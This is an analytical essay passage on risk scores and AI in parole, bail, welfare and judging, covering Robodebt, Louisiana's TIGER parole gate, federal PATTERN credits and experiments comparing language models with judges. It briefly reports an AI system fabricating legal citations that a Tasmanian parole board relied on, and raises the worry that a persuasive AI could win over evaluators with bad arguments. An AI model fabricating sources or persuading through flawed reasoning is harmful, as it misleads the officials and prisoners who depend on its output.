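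One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, stalled the plane. Public discussion was more about their errors than about a design in which the autopilot did nearly all the flying and then gave them control in an emergency.

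A blame absorber is a person who is held responsible for an outcome that a system largely determined. Most bail judges don't fit this description, because they know they can reject a risk score and often do. A clerk who has to approve a new score every few minutes would fit it much better.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when no clerk makes the decision. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated process to claim money back from people on welfare. It divided each person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. The calculation would show her earning A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including the months when she earned nothing. She would then receive a demand to repay benefits she had been entitled to,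 and would have to find old payslips to prove the calculation wrong.

Staff had previously checked such discrepancies before raising a debt. After most of these checks were removed, there was usually no caseworker to blame for a wrong decision. A single wrong debt might have looked like one person's mistake, but the same method had produced hundreds of thousands of them, so the victims could sue together. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and criticised former ministers and senior officials by name.

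A disabled couple in Pittsburgh are suing over the removal of their child by Allegheny County's child-protection agency, which they say acted because of their disabilities. In spring 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against needless removals, reports that all the defendants are human. But it also reports that, according to the family's lawyers, a caseworker told the parents, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk."

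The caseworker's remark is an allegation, and it is hard to reconcile with the county's rules, under which investigators never see the score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. If the caseworker did say it, the score may have reached someone who was not meant to see it, or the caseworker may have blamed the tool for a decision that people had made, as Hood would expect. In either case, blaming the tool has not kept people from becoming defendants.

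A 2026 dispute in Tasmania concerned text that an AI system had apparently made up, rather than a score. Susan Neill-Fraser was on parole after 13 years in prison for murdering her partner, and has always said she is innocent. In 2024 the state's parole board barred her from saying so to the media, and in 2025 it widened the ban. According to The Queenslander's *Murderer’s ‘gag order’ lifted after AI error discovered* (2026), the board had relied on a document by its secretary that cited supporting cases, and Neill-Fraser's legal challenge revealed that the cases did not exist.

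The board withdrew the condition in August, and on 15 September the Supreme Court of Tasmania formally lifted it. The judge found that the board had treated her unfairly in imposing it, and that the condition was legally unreasonable and too uncertain. The board and its secretary were not a crumple zone in Elish's sense, because anyone with access to a law library could have found that the cases were missing.

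Almost everyone who commented looked for a person to blame. The attorney-general said he would ask the head of the board for an explanation. The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* reports that he also pointed out that the board was independent and the government had "no role in its decision-making". This is Hood's second method, in which a politician points to the body that holds the responsibility. In *Need For Transparent, Effective Guardrails to Ensure Justice is Not Denied*, a statement for the Tasmanian Greens, O'Connor (2026) pointed back at him, asking whether A$68 million of cuts to the justice department had pushed its staff to rely on AI.

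The government then commissioned an outside firm to review the board. *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* (Carolino, 2026) sets out the review's terms, which cover any unreliable AI-generated material that reached the board. But the reviewer is not to decide whether any individual breached a duty, so the review may improve the board's procedures without establishing who was at fault.

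### How well blame explains human discretion

If politicians keep human decision-makers so that someone else will answer for mistakes, they would be expected to resist giving a score the final say even when it predicts better. Most have resisted, but there is little direct evidence that this is why, and few politicians would admit it. Parole boards and bail judges also existed long before risk scores. The Tasmanian attorney-general found the board's independence useful, but there are other reasons for that independence, such as keeping party politics out of release decisions.

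Robodebt is a partial counterexample. Ministers were willing to take staff out of the process when they expected it to save a lot of money, and the people harmed by the errors had little political influence. The ministers may have underestimated how much blame would eventually reach them. Ministers who remember the royal commission have a reason to keep caseworkers in future schemes.

Kentucky's bail decisions and the behavior of judges facing re-election provide better evidence that officials use scores to shield themselves from blame. But a judge who feared blame above all would almost never reject a recommendation to detain, and the judges in the mid-Atlantic city often did. Perhaps they expected most failures to be missed hearings, which newspapers wouldn't report. Fear of blame seems to matter more at some times than at others, and it can't be the main explanation for overrides.

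Blame helps explain which decisions governments have been willing to automate. Kentucky's automatic releases mostly cover minor charges, where a failure is unlikely to become a scandal. Louisiana's legislature went further, but its score can only stop a prisoner from reaching the parole board. Legislators who adopt such a rule are unlikely to be embarrassed by it, because nobody can show which of the people it keeps in prison would not have reoffended.

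## Where a score has replaced human discretion

Since August 2024, prisoners in Louisiana have needed a low-risk rating from a computerised tool to get parole, no matter how well the parole board thinks of them. ProPublica investigated the rule with the newsroom Verite News in 2025. The seven criminal justice experts it consulted knew of no other state that uses scores to automatically rule out parole for large parts of its prison population.

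### From rehabilitation tool to parole gate

The tool is called TIGER, for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry, and it began as a way to help prisoners. Under a 2014 federal initiative to reduce prison populations, Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University received $1.75 million to build it. Prisons were to give the most counselling, therapy and job training to the people most likely to reoffend. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said the purpose was to "slow down the revolving door". In an account published by LSU, a corrections official described another use, helping field officers decide which parolees to supervise closely and which to check only occasionally.

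The parole board began using the scores in 2018. Some members refused parole to anyone rated moderate or high risk, but others cared more about what a prisoner had done in prison. In 2021 the board considered Alonzo Allen, who was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun. His parole had been revoked twice before, and TIGER rated him a moderate risk. His warden praised his work on his addictions, and one member asked him whether the score might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was driving a truck and had not broken his parole conditions.

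Calvin Alexander had the same rating and a similar record. In 2024 he was 70, nearly blind, in a wheelchair and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes and learned a trade. Two months before his hearing, prison officials wrote to say that he was no longer eligible for parole. His disabilities are not quite a broken-leg cue, because he could still have sold drugs, but a board could at least have considered how much they reduced his risk.

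The rule that stopped him was part of a 2024 law, Act 11. The bill, McMath, Seabaugh and colleagues' *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), suggests that legislators adapted an exception in the existing law. A low-risk rating had apparently been one of several conditions that allowed some prisoners to get parole with two votes out of three, while others needed all three. The new law requires both a low-risk rating and a unanimous vote.

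### How much of the fall in parole the score explains

About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating when ProPublica investigated, although not all would otherwise have been eligible for parole. ProPublica later compared the first two years under Governor Jeff Landry, who took office in January 2024 and signed the law, with the two years before.

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
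|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Paroled, as a share of hearings | 48% | 26% |

The score does not account for all of this fall. It became compulsory only seven months into Landry's term, and the law added other conditions at the same time. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), a prisoner must also have gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offence and completed a literacy, education or job-skills programme. The old law had required only 12 months of good discipline from those using the shortcut. People convicted of violent or sexual crimes must now usually wait five years after a refusal before reapplying.

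Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, also pointed to an earlier cause. A 2017 reform had made many more non-violent prisoners eligible, and hearings surged. Once those prisoners had left, fewer people were eligible, and more of those who remained had committed violent or sexual crimes. Hearings had already fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023, which supports his explanation. But the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores in the first four and a half months of the new rule. That figure understates the effect because it leaves out prisoners who never got a hearing date because of their scores.

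The last row of the table suggests that the board itself changed. If it had paroled people at the old rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases instead of 185. The gate should have raised the rate of release, if anything, because it removed the prisoners whom TIGER rated as riskier. Those who remained had committed more serious crimes, which may explain part of the fall. But Landry has appointed five of the seven members, and two of his appointees vote for release in about 21 percent of cases. The chair, whom his predecessor appointed, does so almost twice as often.

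Act 11 bars the parole board from releasing people with higher scores, and it also gives the board more discretion to refuse everyone else. Votes must be unanimous, so any one member of a panel can block parole. Tyrone Charles, who was 20 when police arrested him for armed robbery, went before a three-member panel at 53, and a single vote kept him in prison. The board can also cancel a grant of parole at any time before the prisoner leaves, for any reason it considers appropriate.

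### Efficiency, rehabilitation and retroactive punishment

The bill's sponsor, Senator Patrick McMath, argued that hopeless applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. He wanted to "make the system run more efficiently and effectively". ProPublica replied that the number of hearings had been falling for years. That decline makes it less plausible that the board was overwhelmed, though it doesn't show how many people were waiting for a hearing. Landry argued that early release insulted victims and returned dangerous people to the streets. In ProPublica's account, neither man argued that TIGER forecast better than the board.

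The state had some evidence that its parole system worked. Within five years, 22.2 percent of people released on parole had reoffended, compared with 40.3 percent of those who left at the end of their sentences. That gap is hard to reconcile with Landry's claim that parole was releasing unreformed criminals. The board may have chosen safer people, or supervision may have helped them. The figures can't separate these explanations, and they don't show that the board was better than TIGER at identifying safe prisoners.

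The efficiency argument also looks weaker once prison costs are included. A year in state prison costs about $37,000 per person, compared with about $2,200 for parole supervision. James Austin, a corrections policy expert, expects the recent changes together to raise the prison population from about 28,000 to 55,800 in six years. The population had risen by only about 1,700 when ProPublica reported his estimate. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) puts the state's 2027 corrections budget at $816.8 million.

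Critics object most to the score's omission of rehabilitation. TIGER is based mainly on facts such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and includes nothing a prisoner does to reform himself. The law's other conditions cover conduct in prison, but good conduct cannot make up for a moderate score. A job-skills course would meet one of these conditions for someone like Carl Dorsey but would not change his rating. The Lens' *Hearing at Loyola gives a rare look ‘behind the curtain’* (2026) quotes the board's guidelines, which still told prisoners that therapy and hard work would help them impress the board as low-risk, although this was no longer true for anyone rated moderate or high.

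The rule may also be unconstitutional, because the US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor, told ProPublica that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, so removing it through a score that a prisoner cannot lower seems to increase the punishment. The test that the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana used in *Jackson v. Roche* (2019) is whether applying a new parole rule to old crimes creates a sufficient risk of longer punishment.

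A Texas case gives Starr's argument some support. Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* describes a prisoner who needed a majority vote of a parole panel when he committed his crime, but later needed two thirds of the whole board. The federal appeals court that covers Texas and Louisiana held that the change might be unconstitutional. Louisiana's rule is more severe, since it leaves a prisoner with a moderate score no chance of parole. The state could answer that parole was never guaranteed and that some board members already refused everyone with such a score, but Allen's release shows that others did not. The rule was still in force in May 2026, when Webster and colleagues wrote that the board had largely lost its power to an algorithm.

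The score will matter less over time, whatever the courts decide. A companion law, described in the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024), ends parole for crimes committed on or after 1 August 2024, with a few exceptions. As in Illinois and the federal system, legislators have abolished the decision that used the score.

### Credits in federal prisons

Congress had already given a risk score some binding force in the First Step Act of 2018, though it allowed exceptions. The score comes from PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Eligible federal prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, or 15 days if they keep a minimum- or low-risk rating. The credits can move them to a halfway house or home confinement sooner, or bring supervised release forward by up to a year. Prisoners rated medium or high risk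 can earn credits but normally can't use them.

A prisoner can get past this barrier in two ways. He can lower his score, because PATTERN counts recent misconduct and completed programmes as well as criminal history, though someone with a long record may not be able to lower it enough. He can also ask the warden for an exception. The warden must find that the prisoner has made a good-faith effort to reduce his risk, would not be a danger to society and is unlikely to reoffend. An official can therefore still release someone despite his score, a power that Louisiana's board lost.

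PATTERN has needed several corrections since the Justice Department published it in 2019. The department revised it in early 2020 after public criticism, dropping age at first arrest or conviction, which TIGER still uses. At the end of 2021, a departmental review found scoring errors that had put thousands of people in the wrong risk category. A new version with different cut-offs followed in 2022 and was still in use in 2025. Reviews have continued to find that the tool predicts unevenly across racial groups.

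A scoring error does more damage when the score is binding. Allegheny's call workers could respond to a wrong score by reading the family's records, but a federal prisoner with the wrong rating cannot use his credits unless he gets the rating corrected or persuades a warden. The First Step Act requires the department to review and revalidate the tool every year, a regular chance to find such errors. Act 11 requires only a "validated" instrument that the corrections secretary has approved.

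### Vermont's committee and Michigan's pilot

Vermont has restricted releases without making a score binding. Prisoners receive a minimum and a maximum sentence, and the corrections department used to release most of them near the minimum if they had finished their programmes and had somewhere to live. In July 2024 it introduced a policy called "risk containment". Green (2026) reports in *A Department of Corrections policy is quietly reshaping how long people are* that a committee of prison staff now decides which prisoners are too dangerous to release, after weighing past charges, conduct in prison and other factors.

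Vermont's earlier policy covered people with "egregious" crimes and a moderate-to-high risk of reoffending. In June 2023, the state was holding eight people past their minimum sentences under that policy. The new policy can apply to anyone convicted of a felony, which in Vermont means any crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years. In July 2026, the state was holding 63 people under it, and another 53 were waiting for a decision. The current version dates from April 2025, according to the Vermont Department of Corrections' *DOC Policy Documents*.

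Vermont's critics make much the same complaint as Louisiana's, even though people make the decisions in Vermont. A judge told a department employee that a prisoner's history could mean he would "just remain risk contained" however well he did. The employee answered that the department wanted "meaningful change" but was reluctant to specify what a prisoner had to do. Prisons had added no new programmes for the people affected. The parole board can still release them against the department's advice, but its director could not say whether it ever had.

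The committee's discretion has also made plea bargaining harder. Some defendants now refuse deals with a low minimum and a high maximum sentence because they fear serving the maximum. Two prosecutors are exploring whether the department could screen defendants before sentencing, but the corrections commissioner says that is impossible because the decision depends partly on how defendants behave in prison. A score based only on past facts would avoid this problem because a defendant could learn it before pleading guilty. Learning the score before pleading would not have helped Alexander, who was already in prison when Louisiana changed its rule. Vermont lawmakers plan to examine the policy in their next session, according to Valley News' *Lawmakers probe VT risk containment prison policy* (2026).

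Michigan began testing a new tool in some men's prisons on 1 December 2026. It concerns security levels, which affect how freely prisoners can move and what courses they can take, and does not decide release. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, writes that the announcement did not explain how much weight the tool would carry or whether staff could override it, so there is no evidence yet that its scores are binding.

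The expected benefit is also unclear. According to Cartwright, officials think predictions of violence could become about 30 percent more accurate, but Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) gives 30 percent as the intended reduction in the risk of violence. Predictions could become more accurate without lowering that risk if prisons have no effective way to act on them.

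### When a score becomes binding

| | Who gained control | What the score can do | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana parole | Legislature and corrections department | Block parole but not grant it | Efficiency and public safety |
| Federal credits | Congress and the Justice Department | Allow or block the use of credits, with exceptions by wardens | Rewarding programmes that reduce reoffending |
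| Vermont releases | Corrections department staff | Nothing by itself | Public and victim safety |
| Michigan security levels | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Better prediction and less violence |

In Louisiana and the federal prisons, the score became binding because a legislature imposed it on officials who would otherwise have had more discretion. Officials rarely bind themselves to a score. The federal parole board kept the right to depart from its own grid. Oregon's psychology department did adopt a cutoff voluntarily, but the cutoff removed applicants whom its committee would have rejected anyway.

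A score also seems more likely to replace discretion when it affects something the person has no firm right to. Parole is usually at the state's discretion, and the federal credits were a new benefit, so PATTERN limited who could use them without taking away anything prisoners already had. Kentucky's automatic releases, which only help defendants, raise even fewer legal problems. A score that sent someone to jail before trial would take away freedom the person already had.

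Accuracy mattered less in these decisions. Louisiana and Congress both required a validated tool, meaning one whose forecasts have been compared with outcomes, but such a tool can still predict no better than a parole board. Only Michigan has made better prediction central to its case, and it appears to be comparing the new tool with its old classification system rather than with the unaided judgment of prison staff.

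Vermont shows that a government can reduce releases by giving officials more discretion. Its governor's office asked the corrections department for ways to slow releases, and the department already had the power to hold people past their minimum sentences. In Louisiana, a parole board held that power, and the previous governor had appointed some of its members. A compulsory score was one way to limit the board, although nobody involved has said this was the aim. The corrections secretary, who answers to the governor, now approves the tool that determines which prisoners the board may release.

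## Whether superhuman AI performance would change this

Suppose a state acquires an AI system that forecasts parole outcomes far better than any board or checklist. Even with superhuman forecasts, some of the prisoners it recommended for release would fail on parole, because nobody has found a way to predict individual lives closely. The same system might also outdo officials at the rest of their work, such as finding facts, applying the law and explaining the result. Officials have kept their discretion for several reasons, and better performance would weaken some of those reasons much more than others.

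### What a checklist could not do

The 1974 parole checklist could only add up nine items. People had to collect the facts first, then explain the decision and handle any appeal. Current AI systems can do versions of all this. Such a system could read Carl Dorsey's whole file, ask him about heroin, notice that he had changed the subject and ask again. It could also write out its reasons and, if he appealed, answer each of his arguments.

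Recht points out that Meehl compared clinicians with formulas only on information that a machine could read, and language models have greatly enlarged that category. In the Colorado trial, child-protection teams knew the current allegation, but their score did not include it. A language model could read the allegation, and it could also consider anything a defence lawyer submitted. The complaint that a score leaves out anything not on its list of inputs would then largely no longer apply.

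Other complaints would get stronger. Dorsey could check whether a clerk had added up his checklist points correctly, but he couldn't check a language model's weighing of his file that way. The model would give him reasons, but the law professor Eric Posner warned in an April 2026 lecture that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions" (reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). Human judges can also be wrong about their own reasons, but the checklist avoids this problem because its score is just the sum of nine items.

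A system that reads arguments is also open to manipulation. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, thinks AI judges could be acceptable in principle but worries about hacking and people exploiting unexpected glitches. The checklist gave no points for letters, but if a certain phrase in a prisoner's letter made release more likely under such a system, lawyers would soon put it in every letter.

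The long record of formulas beating experts does not show how well a language model would forecast. Most of those formulas applied fixed weights to recorded facts. A language model that reads a file and gives an overall view is in one respect more like a human examiner than a checklist, because nobody has written down how much each fact counts. It may still forecast better than the examiner, but someone would have to track how often its forecasts proved right, as Meehl wanted for clinicians.

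### Which causes would survive

The table lists the causes of retained discretion and what might happen to each if an AI system clearly performed much better than officials.

| Cause | Would much better performance remove it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Small margin of accuracy | Mostly | The difficulty of proving the advantage when some outcomes are missing |
| Missed cues | Mostly, if the system can read files and ask questions | Facts that nobody has found or recorded |
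| Omitted aims | Partly | Disagreement about punishment, mercy and intrusion into families |
| Distrust | Partly | Reactions to visible mistakes, and moral objections to prediction |
| Law | Not by itself | Rules that require a human, until someone changes them |
| Blame | No | The demand that a person answer for a bad outcome |

The first row assumes that someone can demonstrate the improvement. To measure it despite selective labels, a court would still need random assignment of cases or some releases it would not normally make. Proof might not be enough to displace discretion, since few courts let a score decide even the cases at the extremes of risk, where the advantage is already clearest.

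If an AI system misses relevant facts, an agency has a reason to keep people who collect them, but less reason to keep people who decide cases. If Dorsey is too ill to leave his bed, a prison nurse can tell the AI system, just as she could tell the examiner.

When people disagree about what a public decision should aim for, no outcome shows who was right. If one citizen thinks sincere remorse should take six months off a sentence and another thinks it should take off nothing, better forecasting will not resolve their disagreement, even though a language model can discuss mercy at length and apply whatever weight a legislature gives it.

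Distrust may fade as mistakes become rarer, since experiments on algorithm aversion found that people lose confidence in a model after seeing it err. But some forecasts of behaviour will always be wrong, and the errors will include crimes by people the system recommended for release. An AI system that checks whether a prisoner's sentence was calculated correctly is much more likely to avoid mistakes.

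Superhuman AI performance could reverse the effect of blame, because an official who wrongly overrode a system that everyone considered excellent would find the decision hard to defend. The drunk-driving experiments found no clear difference in blame between judges who followed an algorithm and judges who defied it, but they did not test a system with an established record of beating judges. If the public came to expect officials to follow the AI, fear of blame would push officials to approve its recommendations while the law still required their signatures.

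### Language models compared with judges

Most research on AI judges concerns legal reasoning, where no later outcome shows who was right. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case concerned war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The earlier researchers had written four versions, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

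Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the human judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran had little success prompting GPT-4o to behave more like a judge.

Posner's lecture also covered an experiment in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and made some factual and legal errors, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes. Counting departures from the rules as errors may be slightly unfair to the judges, because some legal tests are designed to leave room for judgment.

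Whether these results show superhuman judging depends on what judges are for. GPT-4o had already outperformed the federal judges at following precedent, and newer models may do better still. Posner is not convinced that this is the right standard. He observed that students are also rigid about rules, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner and Saran suspect that the question of replacing judges depends less on AI's progress than on centuries-old scholarly disputes about the nature of law.

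Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* suggests that a strict rule-follower might lack conscience, which it describes as the capacity to see that a technically correct result is unacceptable and look for a lawful way to avoid it. The juries that refused to convict under mandatory death penalty laws did something like this. But sympathy is an unreliable guide to conscience. A judge moved to mercy by a defendant's life story may be moved just as easily by his race or looks, and a war criminal's pleasant manner is a poor reason to decide a point of law in his favour.

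Sentencing gives judges more freedom than an appeal does. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. No correct sentence exists to measure them against, so the researchers used the judges' average as the benchmark. That is reasonable, but it means a model could never score better than the average judge. If judges as a group were too harsh, a model that sentenced more fairly would look less accurate.

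Consistent models can also have human failings. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and needed more persuading to convict, but they reproduced some of the same psychological biases. A biased model could affect every case in a state if its courts all used that model, whereas a biased juror affects only the cases she sits on.

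These experiments make it plausible that AI can take over the parts of judging that checklists could not cover. None of them tested who better predicts what Dorsey will do on parole, which is a question for the kind of study that Burgess began.

### Do people find AI judges fair?

Even a very good AI judge might fail if people refused to accept its decisions. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man who either lost a dispute over a camera, was refused bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision. On a 7-point scale, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. The gap was not noticeably larger when ten years in prison were at stake than when a camera was.

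A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case and found a fairness gap of 0.58 between human and algorithm. Giving John a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29, and making the decision easy to interpret raised it by 0.30. Neither gain differed detectably between human and algorithm. Together the gains were about as large as the gap, so an algorithm that held a hearing and reached an interpretable decision was rated about as fair as a human judge who did neither, but less fair than a human judge who did both.

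Chen and colleagues also measured participants' beliefs about each decision-maker to learn why the algorithm seemed less fair. Doubts about accuracy accounted for about 29 percent of the gap in perceived fairness, and doubts about thoroughness for 27 percent. Doubts about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and doubts about whether John felt he had a voice for only 2 percent. These estimates rest on unverifiable assumptions, but they suggest that better performance could narrow the gap if people believed in it. Participants apparently trusted the algorithm's accuracy less than the judges', even though the descriptions had called both highly accurate.

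Most governments would probably keep a human in the process, at least at first. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants. When a human judge reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges disappeared, even if the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants and partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people rated joint decisions much like human ones but considered AI decisions less fair.

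These participants were judging a stranger's case from a short description. A man who has lost his liberty might care a great deal whether the judge spent thirty seconds or an hour on his file. If the wider public does not, an agency will face little pressure to make the review serious. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing", the use of nominal oversight to make a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

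### Should authority follow performance?

Volokh defends AI judges by arguing that people should evaluate the output and ignore the method. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average human performers do the same tasks, and expert evaluators rate the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it at least matches the average of the people it would replace. To test how well it resolves disputed facts, the organisers should use cases whose true answers they know. On questions of law, it passes if its written opinions persuade the evaluators at least as often as human judges' opinions do.

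Volokh would then promote an AI system the way a law firm promotes a junior lawyer. The partners check each of her drafts until they trust her judgment, then make her a partner and stop checking. If human judges almost never needed to revise the AI's draft opinions, their review would add little except a chance for their own prejudices to affect decisions again. He suggests trying AI first in arbitration, where both sides can agree to it, and accepts that AI judges in US courts would generally need constitutional changes.

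Persuasion is the weakest part of this test. A system trained to persuade might win over the evaluators with a bad argument. Volokh discusses this worry and replies that people have to choose human judges by similarly fallible means. That is fair, but the danger grows with the system's skill, since a superhuman advocate could persuade evaluators of things that a mediocre human judge never could. Forecasts of bail and parole outcomes can be tested more rigorously, at least for the people who are released.

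The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a different argument for algorithms, that they remove inconsistency, or noise, and can avoid some of the mental shortcuts that mislead people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite his suggestion that judges give too much weight to the current charge because it comes to mind most easily. The bail research supports him on noise, which explained most of the worse judges' shortfall in the mid-Atlantic city. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, so an agency would have to check it for noise.

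Aziz Huq, another law professor, examined the possible grounds for a right to a human decision in a 2020 article and concluded that none justified a general right. He proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote his statement that judicial discretion "has had dismaying and socially destructive effects".

Some arguments against AI judges do not depend on the machine making mistakes. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should be liable to be judged in turn. A human judge knows she could one day be a defendant, which should affect how she decides, but an AI system could never be one, however well it performs. This is a rather generous description of many real courtrooms, because a judge with a secure salary and no criminal record may find it hard to imagine herself as a homeless defendant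 addicted to heroin.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even an AI system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be relying on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh would say this doesn't matter. He imagines Judge Hal, a program that applies legal rules, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. He would choose Robby if its opinions were more persuasive. He has a point about cases like those in the test. But how a system reaches its answers is also evidence of how it will handle a case unlike any it has processed, so a defendant in an unusual case has reason to care about it.

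Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman expect AI to change the law itself by favouring codified justice, which values standard rules and consistency, over equitable justice, which adapts to the particular case. They worry that people might gradually come to value what the machines do well. GPT-4o's decisions were unaffected by sympathy, which fits this worry. If courts adopted such a system and saw fewer reversals on appeal, they might count that as progress without noticing that mercy had become rarer. Re and Solow-Niederman suggest, among other things, giving people and machines separate kinds of judicial decision, an idea Volokh mentions.

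Pope Leo XIV has insisted that human beings must remain responsible for what AI systems do. A more accurate system would not meet this objection, which is about who answers for a decision rather than how good it is. But the objection leaves open which humans should be responsible. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, ministers and senior officials took the blame even though caseworkers usually played no part in raising the debts.

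Arguments from equality and responsibility support human authority over an AI system more clearly than they support human judgment in every case. The system might decide routine cases, while legislators who could themselves be arrested set the rules, named officials answered for the results, and people heard appeals. Someone who thinks a prisoner is owed a decision by a fellow human being will find this inadequate, however well the system performs.

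### When a human signs what the system recommends

Human decision-making could also decline without anyone abolishing it. Posner thinks AI is unlikely to displace judges soon, and he expects them to rely on it behind the scenes without always admitting it. Judges would still sign their orders, but AI would largely determine the contents.

Some judges have been open about using AI. According to Kieffaber (2026), Judge Kevin Newsom of a federal appeals court was the first federal judge to raise in writing the possibility of using ChatGPT to find the ordinary meaning of words. He asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping under an insurance policy, though that question did not decide the case. A blog post by Althouse (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that over 60 percent of judges surveyed had used AI in their work. As she points out, these are only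 the judges who admitted it, and the figure means little unless we know what the survey counted as use.

Even when judges use AI only for preparatory work, it can influence their decisions more than they realize. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) describes a review by two Stanford researchers who found that courts were using AI for judicial as well as administrative tasks. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas quoted in the Washington Post, has it draw up chronologies that would take his clerks up to an hour, and calls it "an extra set of eyes". Drawing up a chronology involves choosing which events to include. If the system leaves out the month when a defendant looked after his dying mother, the judge may never learn of it and will still feel that the decision was entirely her own.

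Courts have begun to object to judges' reliance on AI. In February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on a district judge who had told a newspaper about using AI in an election case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", and added that the public must not think judges outsource their judgment. The second concern could backfire, because a judge who expects criticism for talking about AI may stop talking about it, and then nobody will know how much she relies on it.

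Most of the evidence on deference so far comes from risk scores, and it shows little sign that judges follow them blindly. Judges overrode many recommendations, and in Virginia the score's influence declined over the years. In a laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

A draft ruling may be much harder to resist than a score, which a judge can ignore, because rejecting a 20-page draft means writing another one. People already defer to other people in this way, as Pennsylvania's parole board did when it approved almost every recommendation from its interviewers. Recht warns that professionals who spend their time deferring to software can lose their expertise and become complacent. A new judge who had only ever edited AI drafts might not know how to reach a decision without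 one.

A low override rate would not prove that this had happened. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 parole decisions, of which 20 contain a serious error. A board member who catches every error changes 20 drafts, an override rate of 2 percent, while one who signs without reading changes none. An outsider who did not know the number of errors could not tell from these rates which member was checking the drafts.

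An agency could test whether officials check the drafts by planting errors in them. It might alter 50 drafts, for example by counting another man's conviction against Dorsey, and withdraw them before they took effect. The careful board member would catch most of the errors and the other would catch none. The agency could also ask officials, in a random share of cases, to record their own decision before seeing the draft. If officials agreed with the draft far more often when they saw it first, it must be changing their decisions. Where outcomes are observable, they would then help show whether the changes were improvements.

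A third test uses software updates and needs no cooperation from the officials. If a supplier released a new version that recommended longer sentences, and sentences across a state rose the same week with no change in the law or the cases, the judges would have been following the software. Researchers would need to know the date of the update and what the old and new versions recommended, so courts would have to keep the software's drafts as well as the signed orders.
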